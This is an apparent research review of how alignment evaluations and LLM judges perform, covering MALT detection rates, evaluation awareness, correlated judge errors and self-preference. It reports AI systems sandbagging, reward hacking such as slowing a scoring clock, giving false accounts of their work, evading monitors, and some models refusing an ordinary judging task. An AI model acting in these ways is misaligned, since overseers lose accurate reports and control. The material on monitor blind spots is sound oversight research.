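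The error rates still matter a great deal. If one model in ten hides its abilities and the rates in the last row of the table apply, a single answer that describes such hiding would come from a model that really does it only about 19% of the time. Asking many questions and comparing the rates would help, provided the false reports don't all have the same cause. The model that exploited its reward model also never mentioned the aim its habits had in common, which was to get high scores. An auditor would have had a list of odd preferences but would have had to guess what connected them.

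Developers have another reason for caution, because the adapter worked less well on flaws that were already in the model it was trained on. In most of these tests, the researchers trained the adapter on an original model and added the flaw only to a copy. In one experiment, the original already had a flaw, and the adapter got the model to describe it correctly 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when the same flaws were added later. A company could train its adapter on an early version of a model and use it on the finished one, but it would get the higher detection rate only for flaws that appeared between the two versions.

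### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

There is little reason to ask a model about itself if an outsider could work out the answers just as well. Some of the best evidence that a model can know more about itself than an outsider could work out comes from *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to predict how their own answers would change. For example, a model might answer A when the question includes a hint that the answer is A, and B without the hint. The researchers asked the model what would happen if they removed the hint, and trained it to reply that its answer would change to B.

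The researchers worked out the correct replies from the model's behaviour before this training, and penalised it for drifting from that behaviour. It still drifted a little, which made some of the training replies false, because the model might now answer B with or without the hint. Where the old and new behaviour called for different replies, the model's replies matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that might depend on whether a story was told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. A model that had only memorised the training replies would have kept describing its old behaviour.

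Guo and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity at particular points and measured the effect on its answers and on its explanations. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the model used much of the same computation for both. Without the penalty for drift, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. So this knowledge depends on how the developer trains the model. The researchers don't claim that the model is self-aware. Their experiments involved a single known influence and gave the model no reason to lie.

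Models without such training do much worse. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, asked eleven models to predict, before answering a question, whether a judge would call their answer great, ok or bad. The larger models, especially those trained to reason, were often fairly good at this, but the smaller ones typically matched random guessing or did worse. The smaller models improved a lot when given a report card with the grade they most often received on each kind of question, which an outsider could also have used. The study measured the quality of answers rather than conduct, but it shows that a model's track record can be a better guide than its introspection.

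*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict whether further training would make them misbehave. Their forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, worse than guessing (0.5). Stronger models making the same forecasts about them scored between 0.48 and 0.65. This comparison doesn't settle whether the models lacked insight into themselves, because they were weaker and may have been worse at forecasting in general.

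A model that can recognise misconduct can still commit it or misreport it. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it correctly answered that doing so would harm real people. When peralice read some Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its solutions sounded honest, so peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader. On a closer look, the numbers in that account differed from the ones in the model's code, which showed that the account was false and the grader was right.

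### Combining signals in a small classifier

A meta-evaluator has to turn several signals into one verdict. The simplest method is logistic regression, which multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total $s$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the total rises and 0 as it falls. Researchers find the weights by fitting the formula to past cases with known answers.

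Chen and colleagues built a classifier of this kind, but it forecasts what a set of training data will do to a model before anyone trains the model on it, rather than assessing a finished model's alignment. Each forecasting question asks whether training one model on one dataset would make one type of failure, such as sycophancy, more common by a larger margin than harmless training does. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and then gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure, 20 times over. They collected more than 5,000 forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

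The classifier uses four signals:

- how often this type of failure appeared after other training runs;
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, which a language model scores after an AI agent has searched through the data;
- the highest such score for any type of failure, as a measure of how broadly harmful the dataset is;
- how often the model already chose the misaligned answer before training.

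The researchers fitted the classifier's weights on 12 weaker models and tested it on 5 stronger ones, using datasets that were also new to it. It reached an AUROC of 0.801. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.653, the best score among models that only read a sample of the data and gave a forecast.

Most of the improvement came from the signals themselves. When the researchers gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable system than the logistic regression, it ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better) was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the logistic regression. Only about 22% of the test cases were failures, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, better than Sol. A company that uses a probability as a pass mark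 needs calibration as well as good ranking, and here the logistic regression had a clear advantage over Sol.

Weights fitted on weaker models worked on stronger ones, which is encouraging for meta-evaluation because a developer would always have to fit them on past models. But the classifier relied almost entirely on the measure of how broadly harmful the dataset was, so the result is weak evidence that combining many signals helps. The multiple-choice questions are also only a substitute for real behaviour. The researchers also used the signals to remove harmful examples from a training set. In an audit with Petri, training on the filtered set increased misbehaviour slightly less than training on the full set, but the difference was within the margin of error.

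A dataset stays the same whether or not anyone is examining it, which makes auditing one more deeply different from judging a finished model. The generalisation gap and self-audit accuracy both come from the candidate's own behaviour, and the candidate may know what the examiners are looking for.

To see how much this matters, take a classifier with two signals and invented weights:

$$s = -3 + 0.3\,G + 0.03\,U$$

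Here $G$ is the gap in percentage points and $U$ is the percentage of its own violations that the candidate does not report. With these weights, raising either $G$ by one point or $U$ by ten points raises the odds of misalignment by about 35%.

| Candidate | $G$ | $U$ | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves worse in new situations and hides some of it | 7 | 40 | 0.57 |
| The same candidate, if it recognises most of the new tests | 1 | 40 | 0.18 |
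| The same gap, but it confesses more often | 7 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Misbehaves in 30% of all situations and always admits it | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The candidate in the last row gets the best result but is plainly unfit for release. Adding the overall rate of misbehaviour as another signal easily fixes that mistake. Ordinary measurement error is also manageable if the developer reports it. If the gap of 7 has a standard error of 2 points, moving it by one standard error either way gives probabilities from 0.43 to 0.71, a range wide enough to justify more tests before deciding.

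The drop from 0.57 to 0.18 is much harder to deal with. The candidate is unchanged and behaves as badly in real use as before. No choice of weights can correct this, because a candidate with a true gap of 1 would give the classifier exactly the same numbers. The developer could add a measure of evaluation awareness and distrust small gaps when awareness is high. But awareness now seems so common that the developer would have to distrust nearly every small gap, including those of models that behave well everywhere.

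Fitting the weights would probably make the problem worse. The developer needs examples of misaligned models, and most of these would be older or smaller models with planted flaws. If those models rarely recognise tests, then among them a small gap will reliably indicate good behaviour, and the fitted formula will give it a lot of weight. The developer would then apply that formula to a new model that recognises tests far more often.

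## How accurate judges are, and on what

The generalisation gap and self-audit accuracy both depend on a count of violations, which a judge usually makes. Suppose a candidate misbehaves in 1% of familiar tests and 2% of unfamiliar ones. If the judge catches every violation in the familiar tests but only half in the unfamiliar ones, it will report about 1% for both, and the measured gap will disappear. A developer therefore needs to know how often the judge is right and whether that changes between settings.

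### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had no labelled transcripts for checking how well its own judges worked, so it built MALT (METR, 2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 transcripts and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with behaviour that could spoil a test. The two main types of such behaviour are reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a high score) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

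METR gave each judge simple instructions and asked for a score from 0 to 10. The best judges reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-positive rate, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its staff could review roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with GPT-5 and several newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the figures as 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson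 suspect that different instructions would have got them to do it, but kept METR's wording to make the results comparable.

Newer models don't seem to explain the improvement on reward hacking. GPT-5 was also METR's best judge in 2025, so the same model seems to have gone from 87% at most to 98%. Something else must have differed, perhaps the settings or the choice of transcripts, since METR released only 7,179 of them. MALT also has just 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so the whole improvement may amount to a difference of about eleven transcripts.

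The sandbagging result needs more caution because the models were following instructions. METR searched for natural examples and found only some agents that had given up early, which may have been innocent. It then told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, and had another model edit the reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. In one transcript, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task", which still made the sandbagging easy to detect for a judge that could read the reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning, the judges got noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging but not at detecting reward hacking, probably because cheating usually leaves evidence in the code. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag undetected when testers push it to evade monitors. The 80% figure is therefore probably too high for a capable model that is trying to hide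 its behavior.

The reward hacking was mostly real, but METR found it by looking for odd scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from automated classifiers. The test therefore excludes cheating that all of these methods would miss.

Judges also missed some obvious cases. One agent had to make a program run faster, and instead slowed the clock that the scoring program used. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers. METR thinks better instructions and stronger judges would fix many of these errors. It also found that judges rarely gave scores between 0 (clean) and 10 (damning), so a developer can change few verdicts by moving the threshold.

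### Two questions behind one score

Researchers who tell a model to misbehave can label as bad either every transcript it wrote under that instruction or only those in which it did misbehave. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) calls the first method exposure and the second manifestation, and shows that the choice between them can change which judge looks better.

Shin used 720 replies from three chatbots playing a companion. Half came from instructions designed to produce sycophancy, emotional dependence on the chatbot or false memories of the user, and half from matched instructions to be honest. A model labelled only 61% of the first half as showing the intended trait.

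Two judges then scored the same replies. One was a small auditor with 146 million parameters, whose scores came from a simple classifier fitted to its hidden states. The other was a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Shin first asked the frontier model for a single yes or no, and later for a confidence score, with a separate question for each target.

| AUROC for detecting | Compact auditor | Frontier model, yes or no | Frontier model, confidence score |
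|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.834 |
| Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.811 | 0.958 |

When the frontier model can only answer yes or no, the small auditor is better at detecting exposure but worse at detecting manifestation. When the frontier model can give a confidence score, its difference from the auditor on exposure is within the margin of error, and it does far better on manifestation. The reversal came partly from forcing the frontier model to give a cruder answer than the auditor, so it doesn't prove that small judges are better at detecting exposure. In every answer format, the choice of target (exposure or manifestation) changed the gap between the two judges by about 0.2.

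An AUROC can't be interpreted without knowing what the judge was scored on. Suppose a judge always correctly identified whether a reply shows the trait. It would flag about 221 of the 360 replies written under the bad instructions. If researchers scored it on exposure to those instructions instead, they would count the other 139 as misses, and its AUROC would be about 0.80. The compact auditor got the same score while making many real mistakes.

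Shin's manifestation scores may overstate the frontier model's performance, because its answers were compared with another model's labels rather than people's. The compact auditor also had an advantage, because its classifier had trained on labelled replies from the other two chatbots, while the frontier model was given no examples.

The distinction between exposure and manifestation matters for every test with planted flaws. Two of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained sabotaged openly in fewer than 1% of responses on ordinary coding work. If researchers labelled all of that work as bad, a judge that caught every act of sabotage would appear to miss more than 99% of the cases. Confusing the two can also make a judge look better than it is. The small Gemma judge described earlier could tell, on average, which copy of a model had trained on insecure code, but this doesn't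 mean it could tell whether a given answer was harmful. Detecting exposure may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether something went wrong in training, but counting violations requires detecting manifestation.

### When misbehaviour is rare

According to OpenTools, Hall and Thompson's results imply three false alarms for every two real catches. With a 5% false-positive rate and nearly every bad transcript caught, that ratio means about 3% of transcripts are bad, which is realistic for some behaviours. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them and of evading monitoring in about another 2%.

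If 1% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About six in seven of its flags would be false, and it would miss 20 bad transcripts.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that a developer who knows how often the judge errs can subtract the errors. If $m$ is the true share of bad transcripts, the share that the judge flags is

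$$\text{flagged rate} = m \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - m) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

The first part is the real catches and the second the false alarms. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

In the example, the judge flags 575 transcripts, or 5.75%. Subtracting 5% leaves 0.75%, and dividing that by 75% gives the right answer, 1%.

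*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with the two error rates estimated from transcripts that people have labelled. But those transcripts usually come from older systems, and the judge's error rates may be different on a new one. Suppose the developer keeps assuming 80% and 5%, and the true rate of misbehaviour is still 1%.

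| How the judge really performs on the new system | Flags in 10,000 transcripts | Estimated rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 5% false positives | 575 | 1.0% |
| 40% sensitivity, 5% false positives | 535 | 0.5% |
| 80% sensitivity, 6% false positives | 674 | 2.3% |
| 80% sensitivity, 4% false positives | 476 | −0.3% |

If the new system hides its misbehaviour well enough to halve the judge's sensitivity, it appears to misbehave about half as often as it does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem in comparisons between models. A developer who applies the same error rates to the old and new systems would report an improvement of half a percentage point where there was none. The risk is greatest with a poor judge, because the formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. If that difference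 is 20 points instead of 75, any error in the numerator is multiplied by five.

The last two rows show that when nearly all transcripts are harmless, a one-point change in the false-positive rate matters more than halving the sensitivity. Even if neither rate changes between systems, the developer has to measure the false-positive rate very precisely. With 1,000 harmless transcripts, about as many as people reviewed for MALT, a measured rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 points. That gives the final estimate a standard error of about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the 1% being estimated. Reducing that error to 0.1 points would take more than 80,000 labelled transcripts.

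So Hall and Thompson are right about judging how common misbehaviour is, as long as it is fairly common. If the rate is 20%, an error of one percentage point hardly matters. For rare and serious misbehaviour, the correction mainly shows that the number of flags can establish little, and people still have to read the flagged transcripts.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate from the start and lets them differ between kinds of output, which improves on applying a single correction to everything. The method still requires knowing roughly how the judge performs on each kind, which is hard to know for a new system.

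### When the judged system changes

When conditions change, judges can lose at least as much accuracy as in the invented example, where sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%. Safety judges had agreed closely with people on *HarmBench* and similar collections. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges under the conditions in which researchers often use them to decide whether a jailbreak has made a chatbot produce something harmful. It compared their verdicts with human labels on 6,642 replies.

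The replies varied in which chatbot wrote them, the kind of jailbreak used, and the subject. Chatbots have different styles, jailbreaks can distort the text, and subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. When these changes were combined, the judges' accuracy was often close to chance, and on average only slightly above it. Some jailbreaks looked much more successful than they were because the judge called harmless replies harmful.

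The near-chance accuracy makes the judges look worse than they are in general. Because most jailbreak attempts fail, people saved effort by labelling only replies that a separate judge had already flagged. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left the harder cases. The four judges were also specialised classifiers, some several years old, rather than strong general models. But flagged replies determine a reported failure rate, so errors on them matter more than errors on refusals.

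Repeated attempts make false positives a bigger problem. If a test counts as a failure when the judge flags any one of 100 replies, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate will fail a model whose replies are all harmless more than 99% of the time, assuming that the judge's errors are independent. The same would apply to an audit that tries a scenario many times and reports only the worst result, unless someone reads that result. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends requiring several flagged replies before counting a failure, and multiplying the reported failure rate by the share of flags that turn out to be correct. The multiplication corrects for false alarms but not for misbehaviour that the judge missed.

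Even without an attack, a judge may lose accuracy as the models it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 8 and 24 billion parameters to pick which of two answers to a hard maths problem was correct. The training answers came from weaker models, mostly released in mid-2024. The researchers then tested the judges on answers from stronger, generally newer models, the latest from March 2025. Accuracy fell for every judge and every training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

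Judges trained on newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers than judges trained on older ones, so out-of-date training caused at least part of the drop in accuracy. Some of the drop could also be because a stronger model's wrong answers are harder to spot, whatever the judge was trained on. Retraining did little harm to a judge's accuracy on older models' answers, and sometimes improved it. All the judges also did somewhat worse on questions that were not in their training data.

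A few points is a modest loss over less than a year. However, these were maths problems with known answers, and none of the models was trying to get a wrong answer past the judge. A judge of deception might lose accuracy faster. Keeping it up to date would also require new examples of deception by the newest models, which are the hardest to get.

General-purpose judges may improve as fast as the systems they judge. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors that models can find in economics papers evaluating public policies, which rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months. On MALT, the best result for sandbagging rose only from 78% to around 80% between 2025 and 2026. The tasks differ, but one would expect slower progress on sandbagging if some of it leaves no evidence in the transcript, whereas a sufficiently good reader can find any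 error in a paper.

### Many rules at once

Companies now give their models long lists of rules. Asking a judge about the whole list at once is cheaper than asking about each rule in turn, but the verdicts can differ. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asks a chatbot whether melatonin, a sleep aid, is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot calls it generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't mention seeing a doctor. One of OpenAI's published rules for its models is to provide information without giving regulated advice, such as medical advice. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the reply against that rule alone, but found none when it checked the same reply against 57 rules, including that one.

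When a judge's verdicts on the same rule differed, the more lenient one nearly always came when the rule was part of a list. For every model in the study, inconsistency grew with the length of the list. In another case, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking the wheel from a drunker driver, and the chatbot urged them to do it. The judge classified this as encouraging illegal behaviour when it had one rule to check, but as encouraging safe behaviour when it had 57.

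The judges' verdicts on individual rules changed when other rules were listed alongside them. Combining the verdicts was rarely the problem, since a judge that assessed each rule and the whole list in one response almost always gave an overall verdict that matched its individual ones. Asking the judge to reason in a more structured way did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

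This may also be why, in Ahlqvist and colleagues' check of Petri, a judge given a single question did better than the default judge, which scores every dimension at once.

Asking about one rule at a time would remedy this, but it multiplies the number of judge calls and produces more false alarms. If each check has a false-positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, 57 checks will wrongly flag about 44% of harmless replies. The stricter verdict also isn't always right. A rule against regulated advice means something different beside a rule that no topic is off limits, so a judge that sees both may have good reason to be more lenient. Inconsistent verdicts prove that at least one is wrong only if each rule is supposed to mean the same thing alone as it does in a list. Developers can't assume that a judge's error rates on a single rule will hold when that rule is part of a list.

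### How much labelling a judge can save

The safest way to learn how a judge performs on a new system is to have people label some of that system's transcripts. They can then use these labels to correct the judge's average over the rest. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, such a correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

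The limit follows from how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth. If verdicts cost nothing, the share of the original labels that people still need is

$$1 - \rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts and the right answers. A judge that is always right has a correlation of 1 and makes further labels unnecessary. A judge that guesses has a correlation of 0 and saves nothing. When the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model does, $\rho^2$ can't be more than one half.

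This condition is hard to meet when judging alignment. If a candidate behaves well in 99% of tasks, the judge has to be right more than 99% of the time for the limit not to apply. The judge in the example above is right about 95% of the time, while calling every transcript harmless would be right 99% of the time. Its verdicts would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 10%. Even a judge that caught all 100 bad transcripts and raised only 100 false alarms would reduce that number by just under half.

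The theorem assumes that people label a random sample. They can do better by labeling a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others and weighting the results to compensate. In the example, if about a third of the labels went to flagged transcripts, the total number of labels needed would fall by around 60%. This seems a much better use of a mediocre judge than accepting its verdicts as correct, and it doesn't rely on error rates from an older system.

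### Checks to run before trusting a judge

Some checks on a judge need no human labels on the candidate. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a free tool from the research organisation RAND, generates and runs tests on a judge together with its scoring instructions to find where ambiguities in the material make the judge unreliable. Known weaknesses of judges include favouring long answers and changing the verdict when someone rewords the instructions.

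In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks for organisations that have no labelled examples in their own language or field. They tried the checks on eight Norwegian scenarios, in which one model questioned the judged system and another scored the conversation.

1. The scores should separate two models with a known difference in safety. The researchers compared ordinary models with copies that had lost the ability to refuse harmful requests. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, the AUROC was at least 0.89.
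2. The scores should depend mainly on the judged system. On a measure of how much each component affected the scores, the judged system came out at 0.52, the auditor at 0.28 and the judge at 0.25.
3. The scores should settle down when the test is repeated. For the ordinary models, one run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs on a 100-point scale, and the average of nine runs was 0.9 points away.

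A judge can pass the first check and still be unsafe to use, because a model that never refuses is easy to recognise. Gautam and colleagues therefore also checked how judges rated the failures that GPT-5 had rated as severe. A judge with 4 billion parameters called 44% of them minor or harmless. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it rated them again. An average score or a correct ranking of models can hide this kind of error.

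The most useful check on a judge that monitors real work is probably to mix transcripts with known misbehaviour in with the real ones and measure what share of them reach a human reviewer. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that companies publish this share, the share that reviewers then escalate, and how long detection takes. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged on their own, but GovAI objects that this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

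Since planted cases have the limits described earlier, someone should also read a sample of what the judge passed as clean. This is slow. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, the judge passed 9,425, of which 20 were bad. A reader would have to go through about 4,700 to find ten bad ones, which would give only a rough idea of what the judge tends to miss.

A judge that reads one transcript at a time can also miss misbehaviour spread over several. According to *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, some covert sabotage and organised misuse becomes visible only when an auditor analyses many transcripts together. If an agent weakens a security check in one session and uses the gap in another, the judge could correctly pass each transcript on its own. To test whether a judge can catch this, a developer has to plant misbehaviour across a group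 of transcripts and give the judge the whole group.

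## Whether the judge's errors are independent of the judged system

A developer can use several judges to catch what one misses. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of bad transcripts, and staff read any transcript that at least one judge flags. If the misses are independent, only 0.8% of bad transcripts get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each judge's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, 10% of bad transcripts get past every judge for that reason alone. Chance overlap among the other misses adds about 0.1%, so the total is more than twelve times the rate if misses were independent. Adding a fourth judge with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

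A judge's blind spot is worse if the judged system shares it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 judged the transcripts of its successor, Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic's training data presented some harmful shortcut as normal practice, both models may have learned this, and Mythos 5 wouldn't flag the shortcut when Mythos 5.1 took it. Testing the judge on other companies' models wouldn't reveal the problem.

Models can share mistakes for several reasons. Nearly all of them learn from much the same public text, including its misconceptions. Models from one developer also tend to share training methods and written principles. A model trained on another's outputs can copy its mistakes directly.

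### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

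Sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement in the first collection and 7 in the second, so most of the overlap also exists between models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for each model's developer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't reliably provide one whose errors are independent of the judged model's.

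To see how this affects judging, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when nine judges marked written answers to hard questions without an answer key. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The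 researchers also grouped 130 models by ability and found that mistakes were more alike across developers in the more capable groups.

These were exam questions, and the models date from early 2025 or before. More similar mistakes also don't have to mean more shared mistakes, because better models make fewer of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that separates the two effects. Applied to judges that miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of bad transcripts, it gives

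$$\text{both miss} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses and $s$ is the standard deviation of each judge's misses, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The first term is what they would both miss by chance, and the second is the extra overlap. Two judges that each miss 20%, with a correlation of 0.3, both miss 8.8%. If the next generation misses 10% each, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. The newer pair is better, but the second opinion is worth less, since it catches 45% of the first judge's misses instead of 56%.

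Panels of judges suffer from the same overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

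$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

With $k = 9$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could take it past 2.6. (The shared blind spot in the opening example amounts to a correlation of 0.44, so that example isn't far-fetched.)

The nine-judge panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

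Some of this overlap may come from the task. A third of the items were those people disagreed on most, and if nine models settle on one defensible reading while a narrow majority of people prefers another, that counts as nine shared errors. The task probably doesn't explain all of the overlap, because Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes when the judges had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Many questions about alignment are at least as contestable as the ones in these tests.

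### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also favour its own outputs or those of related models, a tendency called self-preference. This is hard to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this by comparing answers of equal quality.

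1. Twenty models answered the same 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.
3. Each model chose between its own answer and an equal one by another model, then chose again with the order swapped. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times.
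4. Each model also compared equal answers by two other models, which showed how often it would pick a given answer twice when neither was its own. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The quality of a model's answers did not correlate significantly with its self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reasonably reported that smarter models are not fairer judges, but it left out the nine models that favoured others' answers. If a bias like Sonnet's carried over to judging misconduct, a company that used the model to judge that model's successor would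 get more false alarms rather than more misses.

Some of the answer pairs that Yang and colleagues treated as equal probably weren't, because GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. A model may therefore have had good reason to prefer its own answer. Their baseline also doesn't seem to remove general preferences for style or length, although they say it does. A preference for long answers averages out across the baseline pairs, which have no consistent direction, but if the judge itself writes long answers, that preference is counted in its self-preference score. This may not matter much to a developer, since a judge that shares the candidate's preferences can be just as lenient as one that recognises its own writing.

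The researchers reduced the bias by having the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority of the five. In four models with a strong bias towards themselves, this cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first didn't reliably help.

### Judges and models that learned from each other

Many developers train models on text that a stronger model wrote. If that stronger model later acts as a judge, it may favour the models that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested this by training "student" models on data from several judges, and found that each judge had a clear bias towards its own students. The bias was stronger for smaller students. It was especially hard to detect on subjective questions, which is a concern for judgments about alignment. According to Tech Times, the effect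 can also arise when the judge and the model that wrote the data belong to the same family, or when one descends from the other. Most companies don't disclose where their training data came from, so an outside evaluator may have no way to rule out such a connection.

Removing suspicious text from the training data may not stop a model from taking on its teacher's traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes picked up the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that violent tendencies can pass between models in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and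 student started from the same base model.

Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The original experiments found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA was responsible there. Even if it was, the effect would still matter to anyone building a small judge, because LoRA is a popular way to train one. A more important limit is that these experiments transferred traits such as a favourite animal and didn't test whether a student inherits its teacher's blind spots as a judge.

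This bears on whether a distilled judge, meaning a small one trained on a larger judge's verdicts, can give an independent opinion. Suppose a large judge misses 20% of bad transcripts, and its distilled copy catches a tenth of those but misses a tenth of the ones the large judge catches. The copy then misses 26% of bad transcripts. Both judges miss the same 18%, compared with about 5% if their misses were independent. The copy is therefore nearly worthless as a check on the large judge, though it may be a good cheap substitute for it.

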